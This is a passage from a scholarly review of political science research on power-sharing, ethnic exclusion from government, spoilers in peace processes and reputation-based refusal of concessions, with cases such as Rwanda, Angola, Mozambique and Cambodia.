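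The challenger is now the side that can't make a binding promise. If it could commit to not using its new strength, both sides would prefer a deal to a war. A state that gives strategic territory to a rival has a similar worry, that the rival will use the strength it gains. Paine concludes that a ruler may choose to risk his survival in office, which many political scientists assume rulers never do if they can avoid it.

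In Chad, one of Paine's examples, a 1979 agreement divided the presidency, the vice presidency and the defence ministry among the three main warring parties and required them to merge their forces. Before the merger took place, the defence minister attacked the government with his own troops, and in 1982 he won. Medieval kings faced a slower version of the problem. They had little coin, so they rewarded supporters with land, and the families who inherited it built up their own military power. The French monarchy founded in the tenth century remained weaker than the greatest duchies for centuries.

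Paine finds another way that war can start even when the ruler is willing to share power. An opposition that expects a power-sharing deal to make it stronger may accept a temporary payment today and wait for the deal. If the ruler knew the opposition would always wait, he would keep postponing the deal, but if he always postponed it, the opposition would revolt. In the model, both sides therefore act unpredictably, and sometimes the opposition revolts.

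The opposition's added strength can also help keep the peace. In the version of Paine's model where the ruler occasionally gets a chance to cancel the agreement, he gets fewer chances when the opposition is better armed. In some cases, the opposition would not accept a deal without this added strength. But it may need more strength to protect itself than the ruler will tolerate.

An excluded third party can make it safer for a ruler to share power with elites. Paine (2020), in *The Dictator's Power‐Sharing Dilemma*, argues that threats from the mass of the population held dictatorships together in Malaysia and South Africa, because elites who might otherwise have plotted against the ruler had more to fear from the people outside. In such cases, however, including one group depends partly on continuing to exclude another.

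Recent data give some support to Paine's concern. In 2025, *Revisiting the Relationship Between Legislative Power Sharing and Autocratic Survival* repeated earlier studies with a new measure covering autocracies from 1946 to 2023, and the earlier results didn't hold. If anything, autocrats who shared more power through legislatures were more likely to lose office to coups and revolts. That may partly be because rulers in danger are quicker to open a legislature. The data also test Paine's model only indirectly, because a seat in parliament gives an opponent much less military power than control of the defence ministry does.

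## Ethnic groups shut out of government and civil war

If bargaining theory is right, ethnic groups with no place in government should rebel more often than groups that have one. Checking this takes a record of who held power in each country in each year, including the many years in which nobody fought. The Ethnic Power Relations data, which Roessler used for Africa, supply such a record for most of the world. Nearly a hundred specialists helped to compile them, as Cederman, Wimmer and Min (2010) explain in *Why Do Ethnic Groups Rebel?*

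### Coding who holds power

The data include a group if at least one political organisation claims to represent it in national politics, or if the state deliberately discriminates against its members in politics. Coders then assign the group one of eight codes based on how much executive power its leaders hold, meaning control of the presidency, the cabinet and senior posts in the administration and the army. They give most weight to whatever matters most in that country, such as the army in a military dictatorship.

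| Status | What the group's leaders hold | Group-years | New conflicts | Conflicts per 100 group-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monopoly | All executive power | 1,672 | n/a | n/a |
| Dominance | Nearly all, with token outsiders | 1,709 | n/a | n/a |
| Senior partner | The larger part in a shared government | 2,884 | 9 | 0.31 |
| Junior partner | A smaller part in a shared government | 5,357 | 18 | 0.34 |
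| Regional autonomy | Influence in a province or district only | 5,433 | 13 | 0.24 |
| Powerless | Nothing, though the state does not target them | 7,482 | 45 | 0.60 |
| Discriminated | Nothing, because the state keeps them out | 4,506 | 42 | 0.93 |
| Separatist autonomy | Territory they have declared independent | 476 | 19 | 3.99 |

A group's code can change, as it did for the Kabré of Togo. President Eyadéma, himself a Kabré, favoured his own group in the army and administration for many years, which made the Kabré dominant. Under pressure to democratise, he agreed to share power in 1991, and the Kabré became senior partners. They still held the larger part of the government, but Eyadéma and his allies in the army disliked the arrangement and launched a coup later that year.

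Cederman and colleagues call a group excluded if it has any of the last four codes. This is broader than exclusion in the strict sense, because a group that runs its own province has a share even if it has no minister in the capital. The difference matters for reading the results. Groups with regional autonomy had fewer conflicts per year than partners in the central government, while groups with nothing at all had two to four times as many as the autonomous ones. (The separatist figure says little about the effects of exclusion. These groups had usually walked out of the state themselves, and all of them were involved in violence at some point.)

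### How much exclusion raises the risk

The 2010 analysis covers 1946 to 2005 and defines a conflict as fighting between the government and an organised opponent that kills at least 25 people in a year. Cederman and colleagues used logistic regression, which estimates how each of several factors changes the odds of an event, with one group in one year as the unit of analysis. They left out years in which a war was already under way, as well as monopoly and dominant groups, which can't rebel against a government they control. That left 24,445 group-years. The regression adjusted for national income, population and the time since the last conflict.

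Excluded groups were about three times as likely as included ones to start a conflict, at every level of national income. Since conflict is already much more common in poor countries, tripling the risk adds far more conflicts there. Cederman and colleagues got about the same estimate when they compared groups only with others in the same country, so the difference isn't simply due to excluded groups tending to live in badly run states. The pattern also held for the 76 conflicts that killed more than a thousand people in a year.

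Recent loss of power had a larger effect. Groups whose status had fallen within the previous two years had about 5.3 times the risk of included groups. Cederman and colleagues attribute this to resentment, which leaders can use to recruit people who want to reverse the loss. Another explanation comes from bargaining theory. A group that has just lost its ministries may still have officers, money and contacts in the army, so its chance of winning a fight is far greater than its new share of power. Both explanations fit Roessler's finding about purged allies, and a record of who held office isn't enough to distinguish them.

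Larger groups also rebelled more. In the 2010 estimates, a group ten times the size of another has roughly twice the odds of conflict. Fearon's model predicts this if numbers help a group win. However, size made no difference among groups already sharing power.

Bringing more groups into government also carries a risk. Wimmer, Cederman and Min (2009), in *Ethnic Politics and Armed Conflict*, used the same data to compare whole countries and found that violent infighting becomes more likely as more ethnic elites share power. With many partners, alliances shift more easily, and each partner has more reason to fear that the others will exclude it from power. In their figures, raising the excluded share of the population from 6 to 32 percent increased the probability of ethnic conflict by 25 percent, while a comparable increase in the number of power-sharing groups raised it by 9 percent.

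Of the 110 ethnic conflicts in the 2009 study, excluded groups fought 90 and groups in government fought only 20. This suggests that exclusion is usually the greater danger, but the evidence on infighting between groups in government is thin. Some of those 20 conflicts were about how much power a group had. In Lebanon, the political settlement guaranteed the presidency to the Maronite Christians. Shiite leaders grew more resentful as their community's share of the population increased, and they joined the civil war of 1975.

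### Grievance and opportunity

Cederman, Gleditsch and Buhaug (2013) argue in *Inequality, Grievances, and Civil War* that inequalities between groups create grievances that can motivate war. *Does Ethnopolitical Exclusion Cause Civil War Onset via Grievances?* (2025) sets out the steps in between and looks for them in individual wars. People have to see themselves as a group, notice that other groups have more power, think this unjust and blame the state for it. They then organise and make demands. They are unlikely to take up arms if the government makes real concessions, but support for armed rebellion grows if it ignores or represses them.

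Many political scientists have doubted that grievance explains much. In the early 2000s, Fearon and David Laitin, and separately Paul Collier and Anke Hoeffler, argued that resentment is too common to explain something as rare as civil war. Fearon and Laitin thought that wars start where the government is weak and rebels can find places to hide and unemployed young men to recruit. Collier and Hoeffler emphasised resources that rebels can loot to pay for an army. On this view, many groups would rebel if they could, and researchers need to explain why a few can.

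Part of the disagreement was about measurement. Researchers who found that ethnicity didn't matter had often used an index of diversity, the chance that two people picked at random speak different languages. Suppose two countries each have two language groups of equal size. The groups share the cabinet in the first country, but one group rules alone in the second. The index is 0.5 in both, so it can't detect an effect of exclusion.

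When Wimmer and colleagues measured exclusion directly, it predicted civil war about as consistently as national income did, even when they used Fearon and Laitin's list of wars. The diversity index was no longer statistically significant. They found only limited support for the effects of mountainous terrain and recent regime change, both important to Fearon and Laitin's account.

This is good evidence against dismissing grievance, but it doesn't rule out opportunity. Poor countries have more civil wars. Fearon and Laitin attribute this to weak armies and police, while Wimmer and colleagues think poor governments can't afford to buy off protest movements. The effect of group size seems to be at least partly about opportunity, since a large group can find more fighters and money. In the bargaining model, grievance and opportunity both matter, because a party weighs what it is offered against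 its chance of winning.

### When rulers anticipate a rebellion

Rulers may consider the risk of rebellion when they choose which groups to exclude, and this can bias a simple comparison of excluded and included groups. If rulers shut out the groups they fear, as Roessler found in Africa, many of the excluded groups will have been more likely to rebel anyway, and the comparison will overstate the harm of exclusion. But a ruler may also bring dangerous groups into government to keep them quiet and exclude only those that pose no threat. The excluded groups will then be unusually peaceful, and the comparison will understate the harm.

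Assigning groups to governments at random would show whether exclusion causes civil war. *Who Inherits the State?* (Wucherpfennig, Hunziker and Cederman, 2016) instead uses a difference between the British and French empires that affected which groups held power at independence but was otherwise unrelated to how likely they were to fight.

British officials often governed through traditional rulers, who kept and sometimes increased their authority. French officials preferred to appoint intermediaries for their loyalty and concentrated decisions in the colonial capital. As a result, a group living far from the coast had a better chance of entering the first government after independence if its colonisers had been British. The 2016 study used this combination of distance and coloniser to predict the inclusion of 167 groups in Africa and Asia. The predicted inclusion made conflict less likely,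 and by more than the simple comparison suggested. If this is right, earlier studies underestimated the danger of exclusion.

In a 2020 reanalysis, McAlexander compared British colonies with one another and found the reverse of the expected link between indirect rule and inclusion. In reply, Wucherpfennig and Cederman (2022), in *Pre-Colonial and Colonial Origins of Inclusive Peace*, pointed out that his measure, the percentage of court cases heard in customary courts, is a single average for each colony, so it can't show which groups the British ruled indirectly. They ran a new test on 111 African groups, replacing each group's distance from the coast with whether it had a centralised state before colonisation. Groups that had one were more likely to enter government in former British colonies but not in former French ones. The simple comparison again showed no clear effect of inclusion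 on conflict, but the corrected one showed a substantial reduction. Wucherpfennig and Cederman describe this last result as preliminary because the sample is small.

A more basic difficulty is that British rule may have affected later violence in other ways. The 2025 article points out that strong local leaders can calm disputes before they become rebellions. If British rule left more such leaders in remote areas, those areas would have been more peaceful whoever sat in the cabinet, and the method would wrongly attribute that peace to inclusion. Research on the British Empire by the sociologist Jeong and others eases this concern slightly, since it found that high levels of indirect rule had only limited or mixed effects. But no one can rule the problem out, so the colonial evidence is best read as a reason to doubt that the association between exclusion and civil war arises entirely because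 rulers exclude their enemies.

### Fifteen wars up close

*Does Ethnopolitical Exclusion Cause Civil War Onset via Grievances?* examines the order of events for 15 excluded groups whose rebel organisations fought in major civil wars that broke out between 1991 and 2021. For each group, it checks whether members had made collective demands about their exclusion before the war, and whether the government had failed to meet them consistently. It leaves out groups that had fought a civil war before 1991, such as the Moro in the Philippines.

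In nine cases, protest over exclusion came before the war. In six of these, the government made no real concessions and repressed the group indiscriminately, using violence against members whether or not they had done anything. In November 1995, for example, Nepal's police began an operation against left-wing radicals in districts where indigenous peoples lived. The random arrests, torture and killings alienated much of the population, and many people joined the Maoist rebels who went to war the next year. In Kosovo, the authorities arrested or questioned more than 500,000 people, half of the adult Albanian population, in the eight years after mass protests in 1981. Several people who later founded the Kosovo Liberation Army were in prison during those years.

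Repression of this kind gives people who would otherwise have stayed at home a reason to join the rebels. If soldiers may kill them anyway, joining adds less to the danger and may even offer some protection. Governments seem to use such repression mostly because they can't target dissidents more precisely. Nepal's police were poorly equipped, had no training in fighting insurgents and knew little about who the dissidents were. Sudan relied on Arab militias against the Fur people of Darfur and gave the militias complete impunity.

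In the other three of these nine cases (the Abkhazians in Georgia, the Chechens in Russia and the Serbs in Bosnia), governments wavered between making concessions and refusing them. Georgia declared Abkhazia's proclamation of independence invalid, but agreed to give the Abkhazians most of the seats in the regional parliament, although they made up less than a fifth of the region's population. The deal collapsed amid Georgia's internal conflicts, and Georgian troops invaded in August 1992. In Russia, Boris Yeltsin at first supported the Chechen leader Dzhokhar Dudaev, then proclaimed martial law when Dudaev declared independence in 1991. Mikhail Gorbachev, still the Soviet president, ordered the army to stay neutral, and the Russian troops sent to Chechnya surrendered without a fight.

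Half-hearted concessions gave these groups parliaments, time and territory with which to organise, and later refusals convinced them that they would have to fight for the rest. Paine's worry about shares that strengthen a rival applies here, except that these governments also failed to satisfy their rivals. All three wars followed the breakup of communist states, when governments were unusually weak and borders unusually open to dispute. The article gives older examples of the same pattern, including the Kurdish revolt in Iraq in 1961, but in less detail.

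The Bosnian case also shows how uncertain the coding can be. Wimmer and colleagues describe the Bosnian Serbs as partners in a coalition government whose leaders withdrew shortly before independence, but the 2025 article counts them as an excluded group. If they left a government that would have kept them, their war is weaker evidence that being refused a share of power leads to violence.

In the remaining six cases, armed conflict led to the exclusion. The Lari and Bakongo peoples of Congo-Brazzaville were part of the government when fighting broke out in the capital in 1997. They lost their place when the other side won, and many of the same militiamen kept fighting the following year. Rwanda's Hutu leaders lost power to a Tutsi army in 1994, retreated into Zaire and soon began raiding across the border. Exclusion may have given such groups a reason to keep fighting, but it can't have started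 wars that were already under way. Three of the six cases come from Afghanistan, so the nine-to-six split partly reflects how one long war is counted.

The last of the six is harder to classify. Sunni Arabs in Iraq began their insurgency in mid-2003, before their formal exclusion from government in late 2004, and resistance to foreign occupation was a major motive. They also feared that the Shia majority would dominate them. The article doesn't count this fear as exclusion because the domination had not happened yet, and because almost any group defending its position could claim the same fear. That rule is sensible for testing the grievance theory but less suitable for bargaining theory, since a group that expects to be left with nothing has a reason to fight before anyone has refused it a share.

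When the researchers removed the doubtful cases and reran the earlier statistical analysis, exclusion still significantly raised the risk of civil war, though by a little less.

### The excluded groups that did not rebel

Every case in the 2025 article ended in war. That suits its purpose of examining how exclusion led to war, but the cases can't show how often exclusion does so or whether indiscriminate repression makes war more likely. Other governments may have crushed their opposition with equally brutal methods, and the sample would not include those cases. The article also can't compare wavering governments with ones that conceded enough to prevent war.

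The larger data set, which includes years when no conflict began, records 119 new conflicts in 17,897 group-years of exclusion, or about one for every 150 years that a group spent outside central government. At that rate, a ruler who excludes one group for a decade has roughly a 6 percent chance of facing an armed rebellion in its name, and one who does so for fifty years has a 28 percent chance. The risk is higher for large groups and groups that have recently lost power, and lower for small groups with no history of fighting.

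Cederman and colleagues report how many years groups spent excluded, not how many groups never rebelled, but their figures imply a minimum. No group could contribute more than 60 years to data from 1946 to 2005, so at least 299 groups must have spent time excluded. Even if each of the 119 conflicts involved a different group, at least 60 percent of excluded groups never rebelled while excluded. The true figure is probably a good deal higher, because some groups rebelled more than once and many countries became independent only partway through the period. Some of the groups with no recorded conflict will have protested, gone on strike or fought on too small a scale to cause 25 deaths in a year, so the lack of a recorded conflict doesn't mean that a group accepted its position.

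## Armed groups left out of peace talks

Unlike most excluded ethnic groups, which never take up arms, the armed parties to a civil war are already fighting, and one that gets nothing from a settlement can continue. Many scholars therefore advise mediators to include every party that could disrupt a deal. Others think that some parties would try to wreck any deal, and that including them in the talks makes it easier for them to do so.

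Stephen Stedman's *Spoiler Problems in Peace Processes* (1997) calls such parties *spoilers*. A spoiler is a leader or party that sees a negotiated peace as a threat to its power, interests or worldview, and uses violence to undermine it. The 2000 version of the article distinguishes spoilers outside an agreement from those inside it. An outside spoiler has either refused to join or been kept out by the others. It tends to attack openly, for example by assassinating moderates or carrying out massacres whenever the talks make progress. An inside spoiler signs the agreement and then cheats. It keeps its violence low and its army intact because it wants the peace process to continue as long as the process strengthens it.

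Stedman also classifies spoilers by what they want. A limited spoiler wants something the others could in principle grant, such as a share of power or safety for its followers, though it may make heavy sacrifices to get it. A total spoiler wants all the power and won't change its mind. A greedy spoiler wants more when it expects to lose little by fighting and less when it expects to lose a lot.

Stedman advises the outsiders who oversee a peace process, usually the United Nations (UN) in the 1990s. They can meet a limited spoiler's demands if the other parties will accept them. If they only make concessions to a greedy spoiler, it will ask for more, so they should combine rewards with penalties over a long period and make clear which demands they consider legitimate. No offer will satisfy a total spoiler, and anything it receives makes it more dangerous. Outsiders should defeat it or, since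 few are willing to fight, go ahead without it while protecting the parties that want peace. Stedman calls this second option the "departing train" strategy.

### Rwanda, Mozambique and Angola

In August 1993 the Rwandan government signed the Arusha Accords with the Rwandan Patriotic Front (RPF), a rebel army of mostly Tutsi exiles. The two sides agreed to share power and merge their armies. They left out the Committee for the Defense of the Revolution (CDR), a party of Hutu extremists with allies in the army and government. The United States and France had wanted to include it, but the RPF vetoed this, arguing that the CDR wasn't an independent party and that its belief in ethnic superiority violated the spirit of the settlement.

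The RPF and the government hoped that UN peacekeepers would deal with the extremists. But the UN sent a smaller force than its commander, Roméo Dallaire, thought necessary. In January 1994 he warned that militias were training for genocide and asked to search for their weapons. UN headquarters told him to search only alongside local authorities, some of whom his warning had implicated.

President Habyarimana kept delaying the transitional government he had agreed to. The UN threatened to leave if the parties didn't carry out the accords, and on 6 April he gave in. Assassins killed him that night. The Presidential Guard and the CDR then murdered almost all the moderate Hutu politicians, and their militias began a genocide that killed over 800,000 people in less than three months. Stedman argues that the UN had mistaken two spoilers for one. The threat to withdraw worked on Habyarimana, a limited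 spoiler who feared his own followers, but the CDR, a total spoiler, took it as a sign that the outside world was not committed to the peace.

Lanz (2011), in *Who Gets a Seat at the Table?*, reports Christopher Clapham's argument that Rwanda's Arusha Accords gave too much weight to moderate parties with no troops or territory, and that the extremists reacted violently because they expected to lose power. Nobody can know whether giving the extremists a few ministries would have prevented the violence, but it seems unlikely, because they were publicly calling for the extermination of people they would have had to govern with. If the CDR, an extremist party, was to be excluded, the accords needed a way to disarm or contain it, and they had none.

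RENAMO, the rebel movement that made peace with Mozambique's government in October 1992, did not look like a promising partner. It had killed civilians indiscriminately, forced children to become soldiers, and become known as "the Khmer Rouge of Africa". It soon began a three-month boycott of the peace process. But mediators had noticed that its leader, Afonso Dhlakama, badly wanted to be seen as a Mozambican nationalist and not as a South African puppet. The UN's representative, Aldo Ajello, used a $15 million Italian fund to help RENAMO become a political party, on condition that it complied with the peace process. Leaders of neighbouring countries met Dhlakama and treated him as a legitimate politician.

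These rewards also encouraged Dhlakama to raise new grievances. When he tried to boycott the election of October 1994, South Africa and Zimbabwe warned him that they wouldn't tolerate obstruction. RENAMO took part, lost, entered parliament and disarmed.

The UNITA rebels took part in the peace talks that preceded Angola's September 1992 election. Both they and the government expected to win and rejected power sharing, so their agreement guaranteed the loser no ministries or provincial governorships. If UNITA lost, it would have little beyond its seats in the assembly. UNITA won about three votes for every five that went to the ruling party. Its leader, Jonas Savimbi, claimed fraud, although international observers found none, and his army seized large parts of the country.

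South Africa and the United States pressed for a government that would include Savimbi, but he kept fighting. He returned to negotiations in November 1993, after the government had recovered territory and the UN had imposed sanctions. By then 300,000 Angolans had died.

The lack of guaranteed posts for the loser can't fully explain Savimbi's return to war, because Mozambique had no power-sharing pact either and RENAMO still accepted defeat. Stedman attributes the difference largely to the two leaders. He thinks RENAMO's leader, Dhlakama, had limited aims, while Savimbi was at least greedy and believed he had a right to rule all of Angola.

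### Aims and opportunities

Kelly Greenhill and Solomon Major objected in 2007 that a party's capabilities and opportunities explain spoiling better than any fixed type does. Much of Stedman's own evidence supports them. By May 1992, only 6,000 of Angola's estimated 160,000 soldiers had demobilised. UNITA's troops stayed disciplined while many government soldiers deserted, and Savimbi's generals told him that a surprise attack could take the country. Savimbi also had income from diamond mines and supporters in Zaire and South Africa. Dhlakama had no comparable income, and the few thousand troops he had kept in reserve were too few to win the war quickly. If he had had diamonds and a fresh army, he might have behaved much as Savimbi did.

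Stedman partly accepts this. He defines greedy spoilers as parties whose aims depend on the costs and risks of fighting, and he thinks inducements might have worked on Savimbi if UNITA had been weak.

Opportunity explains the CDR's behavior less well. Its genocide was followed by renewed war with the RPF, and the Hutu leadership lost that war within months. A party that wanted only as much power as it could safely get would probably have acted differently.

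In Cambodia, the UN limited the opportunities of a total spoiler, the Khmer Rouge, without changing the group's aims. The Khmer Rouge, who had caused nearly 2 million deaths while in power, signed a peace agreement in 1991 but refused to disarm. The UN ruled out attacking them and used its own troops and soldiers from the other factions to protect an election. China and Thailand, the Khmer Rouge's former patrons, supported the vote. The UN held it in May 1993 without the Khmer Rouge, who could still have rejoined the process. They attacked UN personnel but launched no general offensive, and by 1997 the movement had split. Excluding them did relatively little harm, partly because foreign troops protected the election and the group's former patrons supported it.

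Mediators also have to judge a party's type before they know what it will do. Some people with long experience of Mozambique doubted that RENAMO's aims were limited. Officials in Washington thought Savimbi wanted a better deal, while American diplomats in Angola thought he wanted complete power. When a group outside the talks kills people, it may be trying to force its way in or to end them, and mediators may not be able to tell which from the attack alone. Stedman says he classified parties using evidence from the time. But he already knew how each case had ended, so it is hard to rule out that he inferred RENAMO's limited aims from its good behaviour, in which case they can't explain that behaviour.

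### The difficulty of including everyone

Mediators who can't tell which groups are dangerous could try to include all of them, but this makes agreement harder to reach. David Cunningham (2006), in *Veto Players and Civil War Duration*, defines veto players as parties that must approve a settlement. Using monthly data on the parties to civil wars, he argues that wars with more veto players last longer because fewer agreements are acceptable to everyone, the parties are less certain about one another's strength, and they change alliances and hold out for better terms.

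If each party independently has a 90 percent chance of accepting a proposal, two parties will both accept it 81 percent of the time, but four will all accept it only 66 percent of the time. The last party to sign can also hold out for a large share of what the others would gain from peace, which makes agreement even harder.

Cunningham's later book, *Barriers to Peace in Civil Wars*, analyses over 200 civil wars since the Second World War. Its chapter *The effects of veto players on conflict severity* (2012) reports that a war with four veto players is nearly four times as likely to last thirteen years as a war with two. Wars with more veto players also kill more people, are more likely to involve genocide, and lead to shorter periods of peace.

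Some of the association may exist because long wars give movements time to split. But divisions also matter before a war begins. Kathleen Gallagher Cunningham (2013) finds in *Actor Fragmentation and Civil War Bargaining* that movements seeking self-determination are much more likely to become involved in civil war when they are divided.

The party blocking peace may also be a foreign government. David Cunningham (2010), in *Blocking Resolution*, shows that civil wars last substantially longer when other states intervene to pursue their own aims. Ogutcu Fu (2020), in *State Intervention, External Spoilers, and the Durability of Peace Agreements*, argues that intervening states continue to influence their wartime allies after those allies sign a peace agreement. So a settlement that includes every local army may still leave out a state that can get one of them to break it.

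Some groups are too weak to win concessions but hard to defeat. Cunningham, Gleditsch and Salehyan (2009), in *It Takes Two*, argue that strong rebels tend to bring short wars and concessions, while weak rebels can prolong a war if they can operate in remote areas the government cannot reach. Their data supported many of their predictions. A government may see little reason to offer a weak group concessions, even though the group can keep fighting for years.

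### Peace among those who sign

When all-inclusive talks fail, a government can still make peace with some of the rebels. Attacks by the groups left out could draw the signatories back into fighting each other, but Desirée Nilsson (2008), in *Partial Peace*, expects this to happen less often than people fear. The parties to a partial deal know who is missing and can usually predict that the missing groups will fight. If they sign anyway, they have presumably decided they can tolerate the violence.

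Nilsson tested this on 82 peace agreements in 40 conflicts between 1989 and 2004. She counted peace as broken if fighting between the government and a rebel group killed at least 25 people in a year. She measured peace among the signatories separately from peace in the conflict as a whole. In Colombia, for example, the government made peace with the EPL in 1991 while two other rebel groups, FARC and the ELN, kept fighting. On her measures, overall peace failed immediately, but peace between the signatories lasted 13 years.

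In conflicts with several rebel groups, leaving some out of an agreement raised the risk of renewed fighting somewhere in the conflict by 84 percent. The risk of fighting was twice as high for groups that had not signed as for those that had. But leaving groups out had no significant effect on whether signatories fought each other, even when an excluded group was fighting the government.

In Nilsson's data, signing an agreement and receiving a share are closely connected, because agreements very rarely give anything to groups that haven't signed. When she accounted for whether agreements shared power, the difference between signatories and outsiders was no longer statistically significant. She suggests that power sharing may explain why some signatories stay peaceful. If so, taking part in talks may do little for a group unless it also gets a share.

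The findings have limits. Some of the outsiders had refused to sign, so they may have been more determined to fight in the first place. The 84 percent increase also lost statistical significance when Nilsson measured the number of parties differently. Governments probably choose partial deals when they expect them to survive, and a deal that works with one set of outsiders might fail with another. Nilsson's definitions would count the Arusha Accords as including everyone, because the CDR had not fought the government as a rebel group, even though this was the case in which an excluded party did the most damage.

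Signatories can also split. The Philippine government made peace with the Moro National Liberation Front in 1996, and Nilsson counts that peace as lasting, although a faction of the group later fought. *Peace for our time*, a later study, finds that peace after power-sharing agreements is often only partial or regional, as excluded groups keep fighting, splinter groups attack their former comrades, and new rebel movements appear. Nilsson's main analysis leaves out groups that emerged after an agreement, so it may overstate what a partial deal achieves.

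Partial deals can still be worthwhile. If the alternative is that every group keeps fighting, peace with some of them may save many lives, though Nilsson's study doesn't compare partial deals with having no agreement.

### Making moderates look untrustworthy

Signatories may expect attacks from groups outside the agreement and still not know whether their partners are really trying to prevent these attacks. Andrew Kydd and Barbara Walter (2002), in *Sabotaging the Peace*, model extremists who use violence to exploit this doubt.

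Suppose a government is negotiating with moderate rebels but doesn't know whether they intend to keep their promises. Extremists from the same community then attack. Sincere moderates would have tried to stop them but might have failed, while insincere ones might have let the attack happen. How much the government can infer about the moderates' intentions depends on how capable it thinks they are of stopping the extremists.

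In an example with invented numbers, the government starts with a 70 percent belief that the moderates are sincere and leaves the talks if that belief falls below 50 percent. Insincere moderates fail to prevent an attack 80 percent of the time. Sincere moderates fail 20 percent of the time if they are strong and 70 percent of the time if they are weak. After an attack, the government's belief that strong moderates are sincere falls to about 37 percent (0.14 divided by 0.38), and it leaves. If the moderates are weak, its belief falls only to about 67 percent, because even sincere weak moderates would probably have failed to stop the attack, and the talks continue.

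Kydd and Walter find that extremists are most likely to wreck a peace process when the other side thinks the moderates are strong. The moderates most capable of keeping their side of a deal also lose the most trust when an attack succeeds. They apply this model to Israel and the Palestinians. In the mid-1990s, many Israelis thought that the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat had limited control over Hamas, and its early attacks failed to end the peace process. The model predicts less violence when attacks have little chance of discrediting the moderates, and Hamas detonated only two bombs between October 1994 and February 1996.

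In a democracy, opponents of a peace agreement may not need violence. Miriam Fendius Elman (2015), in *Obstructing the Spoilers of Peace*, uses "spoiler" more broadly than Stedman does, to include people who try to block an agreement through courts, political institutions or the media, and a democratic government has limited power to silence them.

### Sufficient inclusion

Under a rule known as *sufficient inclusion*, mediators admit parties that could destroy an agreement or that speak for a large part of their community, and can then go ahead without the rest. This avoids giving every small group a veto and is meant to leave the most dangerous groups without a reason to attack.

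In Nepal's peace talks, popular support mattered as well as military strength. The king and the Maoist rebels controlled the main armed forces, but talks between them stalled. After a popular uprising in April 2006, an alliance of seven political parties joined the negotiations, and the war ended with an agreement that November. Lanz credits the parties' participation with breaking the deadlock.

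Peace talks can be inclusive enough without every military leader present. The American mediator Richard Holbrooke left the Bosnian Serb leaders Radovan Karadžić and Ratko Mladić out of the final talks on Bosnia, held at Dayton in 1995, and dealt instead with the Serbian government, which had considerable influence over them. The settlement still gave the Bosnian Serbs a self-governing republic.

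Nilsson's results are a reason to count a group as able to destroy an agreement only if it can do more than continue the violence. Many of the groups left out of the agreements she studied could keep killing people, but she found no sign that this generally made the signatories fight each other. The CDR was much more dangerous because it had allies in the Presidential Guard and could murder the politicians on whom the agreement depended.

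The CDR would have qualified for admission under the rule, but Stedman thinks no settlement could accommodate a total spoiler. Marie-Joëlle Zahar, one of the critics Lanz cites, argues that mediators should bring parties that threaten the peace into the negotiations and then keep them from developing reasons to break the agreement. That may work for a party that would rather have a share of power than keep fighting. If a party is set on total power, mediators would also need a way to protect everyone else from it.

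The rule also gives armed groups a reason to use violence. A group with too few supporters to show that it speaks for a large community can still show that it is able to disrupt an agreement by attacking one. As in Fearon's model, an attack is more convincing than a claim to be strong, and groups outside the conflict may notice that it worked.

Parties already in the process can use violence in the same way. Cambodia's existing government lost the 1993 election and responded with riots and a threat that part of the country would secede. The UN accepted a coalition that gave the losing side more power than its votes justified. In 1997 that side attacked its coalition partner and drove the partner's leader into exile. During the genocide in Rwanda, the UN and the United States spent two months urging the RPF and the Presidential Guard to return to negotiations. Stedman concludes that even genocide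 had not disqualified its perpetrators from the negotiations.

Admitting parties because of their popular support gives groups less incentive to kill, since they can demonstrate support through elections or peaceful protest. Mediators can also require a ceasefire before they admit an armed group. This may reduce violence during the talks, but only a group that is already fighting can offer a ceasefire.

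## Whether concessions encourage other challengers

States often fight long and costly wars to keep territory of low value, as Griffiths points out in *Who Counts?* (2017). The usual reasons for refusing a region independence, such as its resources, its military position or its importance to national identity, don't explain those wars very well. The government may also be refusing because of its other regions. Groups that see one group win a concession may ask for the same, whether or not the first group comes back for more.

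The excluded party described earlier has a 30 percent chance of winning a war and would accept a share of 0.2. The dominant party would lose 0.4 by fighting it, so conceding is better. That can change if two other groups are watching, each with a separate dispute worth 1. Each has a 5 percent chance of winning a war and would lose 0.1 from the fighting itself, so neither would gain from one. But the dominant party would lose 0.15 in a war with either, so each group can demand up to 0.15 if it expects the dominant party to concede to avoid war. Conceding to all three would lose the dominant party 0.5, while fighting the first would lose it 0.4 if the others then stay quiet. With only one group watching, the dominant party would lose 0.35 by conceding, which would still be the better choice.

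The calculation assumes that one fight is enough to keep the onlookers quiet. Game theorists found this surprisingly hard to justify.

### The chain-store game

In the standard model, a chain has shops in many towns. When a local rival opens, the chain can share the market or start a price war that hurts both. *The Effect of Repeated Play on Reputation Building* (Tingley and Walter, 2011) uses a laboratory version in which a defender meets a fixed number of challengers one at a time, and each challenger can see how the defender treated the earlier ones. An ordinary defender gets 160 points for giving way and 70 for fighting, so each fight loses it 90. If being left alone is worth, say, 300 points, the defender gets 140 more when a challenger stays away than when it gives way, so a fight that deters just one later challenger leaves it better off overall.

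Suppose, though, that everyone knows the defender does better by giving way than by fighting. It will certainly give way to the last challenger, because there is nobody left to deter. The second-to-last challenger knows this, and so knows that fighting now would deter nobody later, so it challenges too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier challenger, and the defender gives way to all of them. The economist Reinhard Selten called this the chain-store paradox, since a real chain would presumably fight the early challengers.

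Uncertainty about the defender's resolve removes the paradox. In the experiment, one defender in three was "committed", meaning it did better by fighting, and challengers knew the proportion but not which kind they faced. An ordinary defender could therefore fight to pass as committed. If half the ordinary defenders fight the first challenger, later challengers who see a fight should raise their estimate that the defender is committed from a third to a half. If they see the defender give way, they know it is ordinary, and they all come forward. The defender may therefore lose far more by its first concession than the share it gives up.

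A defender gains more from pretending when many challengers are still to come. The model predicts that an ordinary defender facing eight challengers will fight the early ones and become more willing to give way as fewer remain. With only four, it should give way more often from the start, and the challengers, expecting this, should come forward sooner.

Students who played the game at Princeton behaved partly as predicted. Those who had seen a defender back down were significantly more likely to challenge that defender. But defenders facing four challengers fought the early ones about as often as defenders facing eight. Defenders also fought too little at the beginning and too much towards the end. They fought more as they gained experience, though some continued to ignore the incentive to build a reputation.

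Even a perfect reputation for toughness deters only challengers who would be worse off if they provoked a fight. A government with that reputation can avoid making concessions to bluffers and weak groups, but it will still have to fight the strong ones.

### Counting ethnic groups

If governments worry about their reputations, those with more potential challengers should concede less. In *Building Reputation*, Walter (2006) tested this on separatist movements between 1956 and 2002. Her main model covered 86 movements in 51 countries. She scored each government's largest concession as 0 for nothing, 1 for reform, 2 for territorial autonomy or 3 for independence. Governments conceded significantly less in countries with more ethnic groups and where more valuable land might later come into dispute. Those that refused one challenger were also significantly less likely to face a second or third.

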